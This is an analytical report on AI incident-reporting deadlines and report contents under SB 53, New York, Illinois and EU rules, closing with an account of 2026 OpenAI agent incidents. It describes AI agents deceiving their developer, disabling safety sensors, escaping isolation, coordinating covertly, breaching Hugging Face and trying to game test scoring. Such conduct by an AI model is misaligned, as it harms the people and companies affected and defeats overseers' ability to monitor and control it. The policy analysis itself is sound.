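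The company would first have to warn a suitable authority, perhaps the local fire department or a workplace safety agency, by 10:00 a.m. on March 7. It should also warn the factory at once, although section 22757.13(c) does not require this. The 15-day report would be due by March 16 or 19. If engineers discovered on April 2 that a training flaw had caused the behavior, the company could add this in an amended report.

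The order of events can greatly affect when the 24-hour deadline starts. Suppose the engineer had found the disabled sensors on March 2 at 10:00 a.m., before the company had decided whether the agent's behavior was a critical safety incident. Read literally, the deadline applies only when a developer discovers that a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk. The company could argue that it discovered this when it reached its conclusion on March 4 at 3:00 p.m., and that it had until 3:00 p.m. on March 5 to tell anyone, more than three days after the engineer saw the danger. The wording allows this argument, though a court would probably be unsympathetic.

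### What counts as discovery

SB 53 does not define "discover", so whether March 16 or March 19 applies depends on how a court would read the word.

The strictest reading for companies is that discovery happens when the first warning sign appears. This would give the state the earliest notice, but a company would have to treat every alert as the possible start of a 15-day period, even though most alerts don't turn out to be incidents. It is also odd to say someone has discovered an incident when they have only seen a mismatch between two sets of records.

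On the most lenient reading, a company discovers an incident only when it formally concludes that one has occurred. That date is easy to identify, but the company can control it. If managers put off reviewing the factory agent until March 20, the report would not be due until April 4. A company that investigated quickly would face an earlier deadline than one that took its time.

SB 1047 took a middle course, since its 72 hours could also start from facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. If the March 1 alert had been clear enough to meet this test, the report would have been due by 9:00 a.m. on March 4, six hours before the company in the example reached its conclusion. A vaguer alert would not have started the 72 hours until the engineers found more evidence.

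The same senator wrote SB 53, which has no such phrase. A company could argue that the Legislature had seen the broader wording a year earlier and chose not to use it, so reasonable belief is not enough. On the other side, the Legislature asked for the law to be "liberally construed", and a reading that rewards slow investigations would undermine its purpose. The law also lets a developer amend its report when it "discovers information about a critical safety incident after filing", so companies are plainly meant to file before they know everything, and discovery cannot mean a complete understanding of the incident. The middle reading seems the most sensible, but a cautious company would count from the first credible evidence.

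The deadline runs from when "a frontier developer" discovers the incident, but a developer is usually a company with hundreds or thousands of employees. A night-shift engineer might recognize the problem on March 2, the head of safety might hear about it on March 3, and the chief executive on March 5. Under general principles of agency law, a company usually counts as knowing what its employees learn in their work and ought to pass on. The deadline would therefore probably run from March 2, at least if reporting such problems was part of the engineer's job.

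Other cases are harder. An outside testing firm might notice that a model is deceiving its developer and spend two weeks checking before it tells the company. The firm's knowledge might count as the developer's if it was acting on the developer's behalf, but perhaps not if it was working independently. If an automated monitor correctly identifies an incident on Saturday and nobody reads the alert until Monday, the company has had the information for two days without any person knowing it. Monitors are increasingly AI models that can clearly explain what went wrong, so it is less convincing for a company to claim that it knew nothing until somebody opened the message.

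Large developers could reduce this uncertainty in their published frameworks. A company could name the person who decides whether an event qualifies and give that person a fixed time to decide, such as 48 hours after a serious alert. A court would not have to accept the company's definition of discovery. But the company must follow its own framework, so it would break the law if it put off the decision indefinitely.

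### Whether an urgent disclosure replaces the 15-day report

Law firms describe the relationship between the two deadlines differently. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer reports to Cal OES within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the risk is imminent. Mayer Brown (2025) describes a 15-day report to Cal OES and a separate disclosure to an authority such as the police.

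Goodwin's reading has some basis in the text. The 15-day provision begins with the words "Subject to paragraph (2)", and paragraph (2) contains the 24-hour duty. This could mean that the 24-hour duty replaces the 15-day duty in an emergency, or only that a company may not use the 15-day deadline to justify staying silent about an imminent danger.

The second interpretation is more convincing. In both July and September, the Assembly's privacy committee wrote that developers would "still have 15 days" to file their report after alerting law enforcement. Cal OES also has to review developers' reports and summarize them for the Legislature each year. If a call to a local fire department replaced the report, the summary could leave out the most dangerous incidents.

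The law counts the 15 days from the discovery of the incident, although the committee's phrase might suggest that a new 15-day period begins after the call. In the factory example, that reading would move the deadline to March 22 if the company called on March 7.

A company that followed Goodwin's version and told only Cal OES within 24 hours might or might not comply. Cal OES is arguably a public safety agency, and it may well be the appropriate one for a threat to the whole state. For a danger inside one factory, the local fire department would be a better choice. The recipient must also be appropriate "as required by law", which is another unclear phrase. It could mean that the company has to disclose only when some other law requires it, which would leave the 24-hour duty with almost no effect. The July draft instead said "in accordance with applicable law", which suggests the more modest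 meaning that if another law specifies whom to tell about a kind of emergency, the company must follow it.

The safest course for the company in the example would be to call the fire department as soon as it finds the disabled sensors and to file a report with Cal OES by March 16. That would meet both deadlines on almost any reading of the law.

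## Deadlines in other AI laws and other industries

New York and Illinois have copied much of SB 53, but they will give frontier developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The European Union's deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | What starts the deadline | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
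| California, SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days | Cal OES | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
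| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | In force since August 2, 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Awareness that the company's model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The AI Office | In use, but voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Awareness of a serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | Formally in force since August 2, 2026, but the high-risk categories start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

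New York and Illinois have also adopted California's 24-hour disclosure for imminent risks of death or serious physical injury, in almost the same words.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Lawmakers had approved an earlier version and then replaced much of its text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They kept the 72-hour deadline, which was already in the bill in the summer of 2025.

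The statute, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or within 72 hours of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. It doesn't specify which applies if the two moments differ. A court would more likely apply whichever came first than accept a company's argument that it can wait for its own determination. A company will nearly always have a reasonable belief before it reaches a formal conclusion, so if it could wait, the reasonable-belief trigger would hardly ever matter.

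New York's law therefore settles whether a company can postpone its deadline by investigating slowly, which SB 53 leaves open. It uses almost the same phrase that Senator Wiener used in SB 1047. Companies can still disagree about how much evidence makes a belief reasonable.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is simpler because it has only the reasonable-belief test. The developer must send its report to both the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act doesn't require large developers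 to publish a safety framework until 2028, so for the first year Illinois will have no frameworks required by its own law to compare with incident reports.

State Representative Daniel Didech said Illinois's reporting provisions "closely mirror what is already law in New York and California", the television station WAND reported.

Both states also adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, including its gaps. In all three states, however short the deadline, a developer does not have to report stolen model weights unless somebody is hurt.

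A company subject to all three laws will in practice have to work to the 72-hour deadline. It will need to collect the facts and get its lawyers' approval within three days, and it could then send Cal OES the same document. But it can wait the full 15 days to send it, so California could be the last of the three states to hear about an incident at a Californian company. The New York office is allowed but not required to pass reports on to other government bodies.

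The American Enterprise Institute, which published a report on the three laws in October 2026, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The deadlines are a small test of that view, since three states that agree on almost everything else about incident reporting have already chosen two different ones.

### The European deadlines

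Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't give one either, because it covers only Article 73, as the law firm Freshfields points out.

The numbers come from the Code of Practice. A company that signs it agrees to send the AI Office a first report within a fixed time after learning that its model was involved:

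- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment.

A company has longer to report a death than a power failure. One possible reason is that an infrastructure failure can spread while officials wait, whereas the company may need time to find out whether its model had anything to do with a death.

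The Code is not binding, so a company that hasn't signed it could argue that 20 days was not an undue delay. That would be risky, because the Code and the Commission's guidelines are the most authoritative reading of the duty short of a court ruling, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Unlike SB 53, the AI Act essentially applies only to models that a company has placed on the EU market, according to the institute, and its application to a model that stays inside the company is uncertain.

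Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The compliance guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting* lists time limits similar to the Code's: 15 days in general, 10 for a death and 2 for the most severe or widespread cases. The company must report sooner if it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

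Article 73's reporting duty has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but it seems to have no systems to apply to until December 2, 2027. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards for high-risk systems were running late. The amended timetable, in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, delays only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but the delayed sections contain the rules that make a system high-risk. Those rules start on December 2, 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. This would explain why official sources have given both August 2026 and the later dates.

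The July law also gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office will receive serious incident reports about them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). When the high-risk rules start, a frontier developer may therefore be able to report to one European office about both its model and its own products. A hospital software firm that builds on another company's model will still report to a national authority.

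### Rules elsewhere and in Congress

Many other governments have written rules for general-purpose AI, but few of those rules are binding. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, covering four areas of governance, including serious incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty were active in at least three areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Much of the rest was in guidance and national strategies, which a company can ignore without breaking the law.

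The survey found that reporting duties usually use reporting channels that governments had built for other purposes, and fall on companies using AI, such as supervised firms and online platforms, but seldom on the company that built the model. If a frontier model causes a failure at a bank, the bank may have a deadline under financial law while the developer has none.

In the United States, a federal law could replace the state deadlines. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute on Senator Maria Cantwell's frontier AI framework, Londono (2026) argued that a federal law should override state laws because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing.

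New York and Illinois have prepared for a milder outcome in which federal and state law coexist. Each lets a developer meet the state's reporting duty by following a state-approved federal rule, as long as that rule is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. SB 53 has a similar provision. In New York, the developer would have to send the state a copy of each report when it sent the original to the federal authorities.

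The choice between these approaches could decide how quickly states hear of an incident. If Congress set a single 15-day deadline and preempted state rules, New York and Illinois would lose their 72-hour reports. Without preemption, New York's 72-hour deadline would remain in force, because the state could hardly call a deadline five times as long "substantially equivalent". New York would be more likely to approve a federal deadline of 72 hours, but Illinois might still refuse, because it will approve only a federal rule that also requires independent audits.

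### Drugs, medical devices, cyberattacks and nuclear plants

SB 53's 15-day deadline matches a much older one in US drug regulations. A company that sells a medicine must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about any side effect that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. The FDA changed the deadline from 15 working days to 15 calendar days in 1997, largely to match an international standard. The number was therefore chosen partly so that drug companies could use the same deadline across countries, rather than by measuring how long an investigation takes.

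The FDA has also had to decide what counts as discovery. For medicines on sale, its guidance starts the 15 days once the company knows of four things: an identifiable patient, an identifiable person reporting the reaction, a suspect drug and a harmful event. The company doesn't have to believe that the drug was to blame. For medicines still in clinical trials, the 15 days start later, when the company running the trial determines that the case qualifies. But if an unexpected reaction to the drug is fatal or life-threatening, the company has only seven days from first receiving the information, so it can't wait for its own conclusion. A California regulator could define discovery in much the same way, although a list of four facts would be harder to write for deception by an AI model than for a drug reaction.

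A 15-day wait is easier to defend for drugs than for AI. Officials learn about a drug mainly by combining many reports, and one patient's reaction doesn't make the next patient's more likely. A fault in a frontier model exists in every copy, and an attacker who finds it can exploit it again within minutes.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 gives manufacturers 2 days to report a serious threat to public health, 10 days to report a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. Article 73 of the AI Act sets the same three deadlines, in roughly the same order of urgency.

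Deadlines for cyberattacks are shorter, because an intruder may still be inside the network and may be attacking other companies in the same way. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives companies 72 hours to report after they reasonably believe that a significant incident has occurred. Congress left the details to a federal agency but barred it from requiring these reports any sooner. Unlike California's 24-hour deadline, the act's 24-hour deadline starts when a company pays a ransom.

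NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. According to its preamble, a fast warning helps stop an attack from spreading and lets the victim ask for help, while a detailed report lets others learn from what happened. The preamble also states that reporting should not take staff away from dealing with the attack.

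When the nuclear plant in Ortega's example reported its containment problem in 2024, US rules gave operators one hour to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission after declaring an emergency, and four or eight hours for certain less serious events. A written report was due within 60 days. When the commission issued the notification rule in 1983, it said it needed to know quickly about events that might require immediate action to protect the public or were likely to alarm people. Such short deadlines are workable because the commission has staff on duty at all hours who understand reactors. A one-hour deadline for AI incidents would achieve little if nobody at the receiving office could understand the report.

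All these industries usually require further reports after the first. The nuclear operator must submit a written account, the drug company must investigate and send new information within another 15 days, and NIS2 requires a final report. The EU Code also requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

California, New York and Illinois don't require a second report. New York and Illinois set a 72-hour deadline, shorter than California's 15 days, but kept California's rule that a company "may" amend its report. A developer could send New York a few lines on the third day, find the cause on the tenth and never report it. The shorter deadline could therefore leave New York with less information than California about why an incident happened.

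**Which deadlines lawmakers borrowed.** It is well documented that New York took much of its text from California and that Illinois modeled its act on both. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged taking the general idea of reporting AI failures from "adverse event reporting" in medicine, but they did not recommend a number of days. The legislative analyses of SB 53 don't mention the FDA's 15-day deadline, so the match may be a coincidence.

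The evidence of copying is stronger for the EU. The AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation have the same three deadlines and the same allowance for incomplete first reports. The AI Act's drafters clearly knew the older regulation, since Article 73 has a special rule for medical devices already covered by it, and they probably copied its deadlines. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois resembles the American cyber deadline, including its test of reasonable belief, but may not have been copied from it.

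### The March example under every rule

Suppose the events at the robot factory take place in March 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws will be in force. Assume also that the developer is subject to all the rules and has signed the EU Code. At 9:00 a.m. on March 1, a monitor flags odd messages from the agent. At 3:00 p.m. on March 4, the company concludes that this is a critical safety incident. At 10:00 a.m. on March 6, it finds that the agent has switched off the safety sensors.

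| Due | What the company must file |
|---|---|
| March 4, 9:00 a.m. | Reports to New York and Illinois, if the first alert already supported a reasonable belief |
| March 7, 10:00 a.m. | The 24-hour disclosure to a suitable authority, under all three state laws |
| March 7, 3:00 p.m. | Reports to New York and Illinois at the very latest |
| March 11 | A report to the EU's AI Office, if switching off the sensors was a serious cybersecurity breach |
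| March 16 or 19 | The 15-day report to Cal OES, depending on what counts as discovery |

One phone call might satisfy all three states on March 7, because each law requires disclosure to an authority suited to the incident and none requires that authority to belong to its own state. The written reports are separate. The consultancy RSM advises companies to run incident response as a single function whichever authority receives the report. That seems sensible here, since three sets of officials could otherwise receive different accounts.

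The European entry is doubtful because nobody has been hurt. Deceiving the developer is not a serious incident under the AI Act, so the company would have to report only if the agent's tampering amounted to a cyberattack. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the Code covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. The company might reply that an agent misusing access it already had is a malfunction, not a breach. Article 73 would not require a report in March 2027, because the rules for AI in machinery don't start until August 2028.

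The earliest deadline could also produce the least informative report. If the company reported to New York and Illinois on the morning of March 4, it would describe some false status messages. Two days later it would find the disabled sensors, which are far more dangerous. It would then have to tell an authority such as the local fire department, but not the New York office or the Illinois agency, unless the sensors counted as a second critical safety incident. The report to Cal OES, which is not due until March 16 at the earliest, would be more likely to include them.

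An injury would start an EU reporting deadline and new state deadlines. Suppose a robot seriously injures a worker on March 8 at 2:00 p.m., and the developer learns at once that its agent was responsible. If the agent was out of the developer's control, this is probably a new critical safety incident. The developer would then have to report it to New York and Illinois by 2:00 p.m. on March 11, and to California by March 23. The Code's deadline would also be March 23, or March 18 if the worker died on March 8. Missing these deadlines could be expensive because the penalties add up. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents and found that a single decision by an AI system can break several laws at once.

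If the company resolved the incident on April 2 after tracing it to a flaw in the agent's training, it would have to send the AI Office a final report by June 1 explaining the cause. It could send the same explanation to officials in California, New York and Illinois, but those states' laws would not require it.

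## What a report contains and what the state does with it

A 15-day report can be very short. According to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, Cal OES's reporting form must cover four things:

- the date of the critical safety incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as one;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

In the factory example, a report of a few lines would seem to satisfy the law. The developer could write that the incident began on March 1, that an agent deceived the company in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, that the agent sent false status messages while scheduling a customer's robots, and that the incident did not involve internal use.

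An official who read the four fields would not learn why the agent sent false messages, which safeguards failed, how long the company took to notice or how many people worked beside the robots. The fields don't include the name of the model either. If an incident qualifies because somebody was hurt, the company has to mention the injury but need not say how many people were hurt.

The form also doesn't have to include the date the company discovered the incident, even though the 15-day deadline runs from that date. If a company reported a January injury in June, Cal OES could not tell from the required fields whether the company had met the deadline.

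The question about internal use helps officials check what large developers have told them about risk. These developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. If a company's April summary called it very unlikely that an agent would evade monitoring inside the company, and a May report described an agent doing so, officials would have strong reason to doubt the assessment.

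The four fields are a minimum, so Cal OES could add questions to the form, but it is less clear that a company would have to answer them. The only regulations that this section of the law explicitly allows Cal OES to write are about federal reporting rules.

### Fuller reports

Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice agree to provide much more. Their reports cover the incident's start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. They also include a root cause analysis, which explains which model outputs led to the incident and what produced them, including any safeguards that failed. For the factory agent, the developer would have to explain why the agent sent false messages and why the developer's monitoring did not prevent them.

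A company will rarely know all this in the first few days, so the rules have to specify what it must provide at once and what can wait. Sidhu and colleagues compared the European Commission's draft templates with proposals from the OECD and from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, and found that the three differ considerably in how they handle causes. Under the Commission's draft, a company first reports only what went wrong and the likely cause, then gives the root cause in the final report. The OECD and CSET would collect detailed categories of cause from the start, which in the OECD's case include overreliance on the system, intentional misuse and human error.

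Sidhu and colleagues trace such differences to a lack of agreement about what incident reports are for. A report could contain enough information for an outsider to work out the cause, or it could simply alert an authority to an incident that needs investigation.

Their own template is a compromise in which the first report would contain what a company can reasonably be expected to know, and follow-up reports would add the rest. The authority would number each incident so that officials could link the reports. The company would mark the dates, the number of people affected and the economic damage as known, estimated or unknown. This would partly answer the objection of California's business groups that a company might not have all the facts in time.

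| Information | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Template by Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | One date | Start and end | Start, detection and end |
| Model | Not listed | Required | Name and version required |
| People affected | Not listed | Required | Who and how required; numbers optional |
| Safeguards | Not listed | Any failures, as part of the root cause analysis | Optional |
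| Cause | Not listed | Root cause analysis | Suspected factors required at first; fuller analysis can follow |

The template is a proposal, and the paper does not report a trial of it. The template could reasonably have required companies to report from the start which safeguards were switched on. A company usually knows this on the first day, and other developers with similar safeguards would benefit from hearing that those safeguards had failed. Companies could report the number of victims later, once it is known.

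California's short form is defensible if its purpose is only to alert officials. But then somebody at Cal OES has to follow up.

### Review by Cal OES

Developers and members of the public can file confidentially through the same online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. This probably saves time, since anyone can use the portal to complain about anything. But it also allows Cal OES to leave unread a report from a nurse or factory engineer about an injury that the developer has missed or kept quiet about.

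SB 53 does not define "review" or set a deadline for it. Its reporting section also does not give Cal OES the power to demand a company's logs, question its engineers or order it to fix a fault. For now, Cal OES can read a report and pass it on, but it would need the company's cooperation or another agency's powers to do much more. In November 2026, the Governor of California released recommendations that would require companies to develop verified plans for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

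Cal OES may also have very few people to read the reports. The Governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 included two positions and $618,000 a year for its work on SB 53, compared with three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for evacuating pets, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The stated purpose of the SB 53 money was to set up channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries, and it did not mention analyzing them. The committee's staff noted that lawmakers' earlier cost estimates had left out Cal OES because of late amendments to the bill.

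Two people could easily handle a few reports a year, and Cal OES could borrow staff from its cybersecurity center. But whoever reads the reports would need to understand frontier models well enough to notice when a company has left something out. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the 2025 California report, told CalMatters before SB 53 took effect that its impact would depend heavily on how the state implemented and enforced it.

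Scott Singer, who worked on the 2025 report, led a successor to it for the Carnegie Endowment, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), on how to put SB 53 into practice. Singer and his colleagues count how officials triage information about incidents among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious, and they want California to make sure the government gets enough information about the serious ones.

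The four required fields are a poor basis for triage. Suppose Cal OES receives two reports on the same morning, each describing an agent that deceived its developer to avoid monitoring. One agent ran on a single test server and is now switched off, while the other is still running in thousands of customers' systems. The two reports could be almost identical and still comply with the law. If developers also had to report how many copies of the model are affected and whether they are still running, officials would know which company to call first.

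The state also has to compete for people who could do this work. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined Cal OES. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 report and contributed to the Carnegie report, has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, has moved to OpenAI.

### Penalties for not reporting

Failing to report an incident is one of the violations that can cost a large frontier developer up to $1 million. The amount depends on how serious the violation is, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2025).

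SB 53's penalty clause covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A startup could raise $2 billion from investors, train a frontier model and ignore the reporting rules without risking this penalty if its revenue stayed at or below that level. The Attorney General might still be able to sue it under California's general law against unfair business practices.

The wording also leaves some doubt about whether the penalty covers emergencies. It applies to a failure to "report" an incident, whereas the 24-hour rule requires a company to "disclose" one. A company that never called the police could argue that the penalty doesn't apply. The argument is weak, since disclosing an incident to an authority is a way of reporting it, but lawmakers could have prevented it by using the same verb in both provisions.

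A $1 million penalty is 0.005 percent of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The clause does not increase the penalty for each day a report is late. A lawsuit could still hurt a company's reputation, so the size of the penalty may matter less than the chance of being caught.

That chance is hard to estimate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Cal OES is unlikely to notice a missing report by reading the ones it receives. The state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, may be better placed to look for violations. The budget proposal gave the department $2.2 million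 and eight positions for SB 53, four times as many positions as it gave Cal OES.

### Federal rules in place of the state report

As in New York and Illinois, a developer may eventually be able to follow an approved federal rule instead of California's own. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if it passes the same test of equivalence and also aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to use the substitute must first declare this to Cal OES. The developer then counts as complying with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and breaks state law if it doesn't.

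Because guidance documents qualify, a voluntary federal standard could become binding on a company that chose this route. The company could later revoke its declaration, but would then have to report to Cal OES again. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions, for example after a new administration weakens it.

The federal rule does not have to require any report to California, and SB 53 does not require the company to send the state a copy, whereas New York's law will require one. A company could report an incident in San Francisco to an agency in Washington, and Cal OES might hear of it only if that agency passed it on. This would spare companies from reporting the same event twice but make it harder for California to monitor incidents itself. The question is not yet pressing, since the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law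 in September 2026, as Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, noted.

### Who can see a report

Cal OES or the Attorney General may send a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. CalMatters points out that lawmakers may therefore receive redacted copies.

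The list of recipients does not include other AI developers, other states or foreign governments. If the factory agent found a way around a monitoring tool that five other companies also used, SB 53 would not require anyone to warn those companies. Cal OES might still be able to issue a general warning without sharing the report.

SB 53 exempts the reports from the California Public Records Act, so the public cannot get them through records requests. The exemption also covers reports that members of the public submit, but it does not stop them or the developer from publishing their own accounts. Because it applies only to records requests, a judge might still order a company to produce its report in a lawsuit.

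The public will instead have to rely on a yearly summary. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Governor and the Legislature a report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It will not cover incidents that Cal OES never reviewed, which could include some that only a member of the public reported or that a developer reported only to a federal agency.

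Few companies train frontier models, so it will be hard to make the summary both anonymous and informative. If Cal OES received three reports in a year, even a sentence about the kind of product involved might identify the company. The summary will also be slow, since an incident that a company reports in January 2027 might not appear in it until January 2028.

Cal OES does not appear to have published a count of the reports it has received in 2026. The first summary is not yet overdue, and the state's online list of reports that agencies owe the Legislature shows no filing so far (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). Cal OES and two frontier developers were on the agenda for the California State Assembly's August 10 hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). At the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan,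 who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

If the first published summary shows no incidents, the companies may have had none to report, or they may have failed to report some. The count can also leave out serious events that fall outside the definition. A Cal OES official said at the same hearing that a much-publicized attack by OpenAI's agents on another company "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

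### Confidentiality and publication

Security is probably the best reason to keep the reports secret. A good report on the factory agent would explain how it got around its monitoring. Until the developer fixed the weakness, anyone who read the report could try to exploit it, and other companies might have the same weakness. Reports can also contain trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models or what its monitors check for.

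Secrecy may also make companies more candid. A few sentences can satisfy SB 53, so nearly everything useful in a report is voluntary. If journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers could read the report, the company's lawyers would probably cut it to the minimum. They might also advise that a doubtful case did not qualify as a critical safety incident. Bad publicity could easily cost a large developer more than the maximum penalty of $1 million, so a company that expected its report to become public might risk the penalty rather than report.

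On the other hand, publication would make it easier to catch companies that fail to report. A customer who knew about an injury could check whether the developer had reported it and alert the Attorney General if it had not. Outside researchers could also find patterns that a small office would miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite studies of public incident databases that identified recurring kinds of harm and gaps between the risks developers expected and what happened. Nobody outside government can do such research with California's reports.

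Secrecy also limits what the law can contribute to public debate. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as favoring disclosure over direct control, in the belief that disclosure can provide the information future AI policy will need. Legislators may get that information from confidential copies, but voters and most researchers will have only the yearly totals.

The security argument is much weaker once the developer has fixed the problem, yet SB 53's exemption has no end date. The state could publish a redacted version of each report after six months, or later if the weakness still existed. This would protect candor less, because companies would know that outsiders would eventually read what they wrote. As a compromise, the state could publish the facts of the incident and keep the company's analysis of its own mistakes confidential.

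## The 2026 OpenAI agent incidents and the limits of the law

Just over six months after SB 53 took effect, several hundred AI agents escaped from a test inside OpenAI and attacked another company. Cal OES took the position that OpenAI did not have to report the incident. In a separate case, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not hear about it for almost three months.

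### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and data sets, disclosed on July 16, 2026 that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

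The agents had been taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI said in an August technical report that it had switched off the safeguards from its public products because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model the company never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale. The agents reached the public internet on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

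OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack without being told to. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the software that scored the test. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

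The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but not of what OpenAI's staff knew. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and focused on July 7 to 13. Their agreed scope excluded earlier incidents and OpenAI's own response. They also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

OpenAI's report gives more of the earlier history. In May, agents in training left notes for one another on an internal software service, and by May 26 some agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed around that time. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the hacking test, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5 staff found that agents had taken control of the internal service. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the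 hacking tests on July 7. A day later, agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### Whether the attack was a critical safety incident

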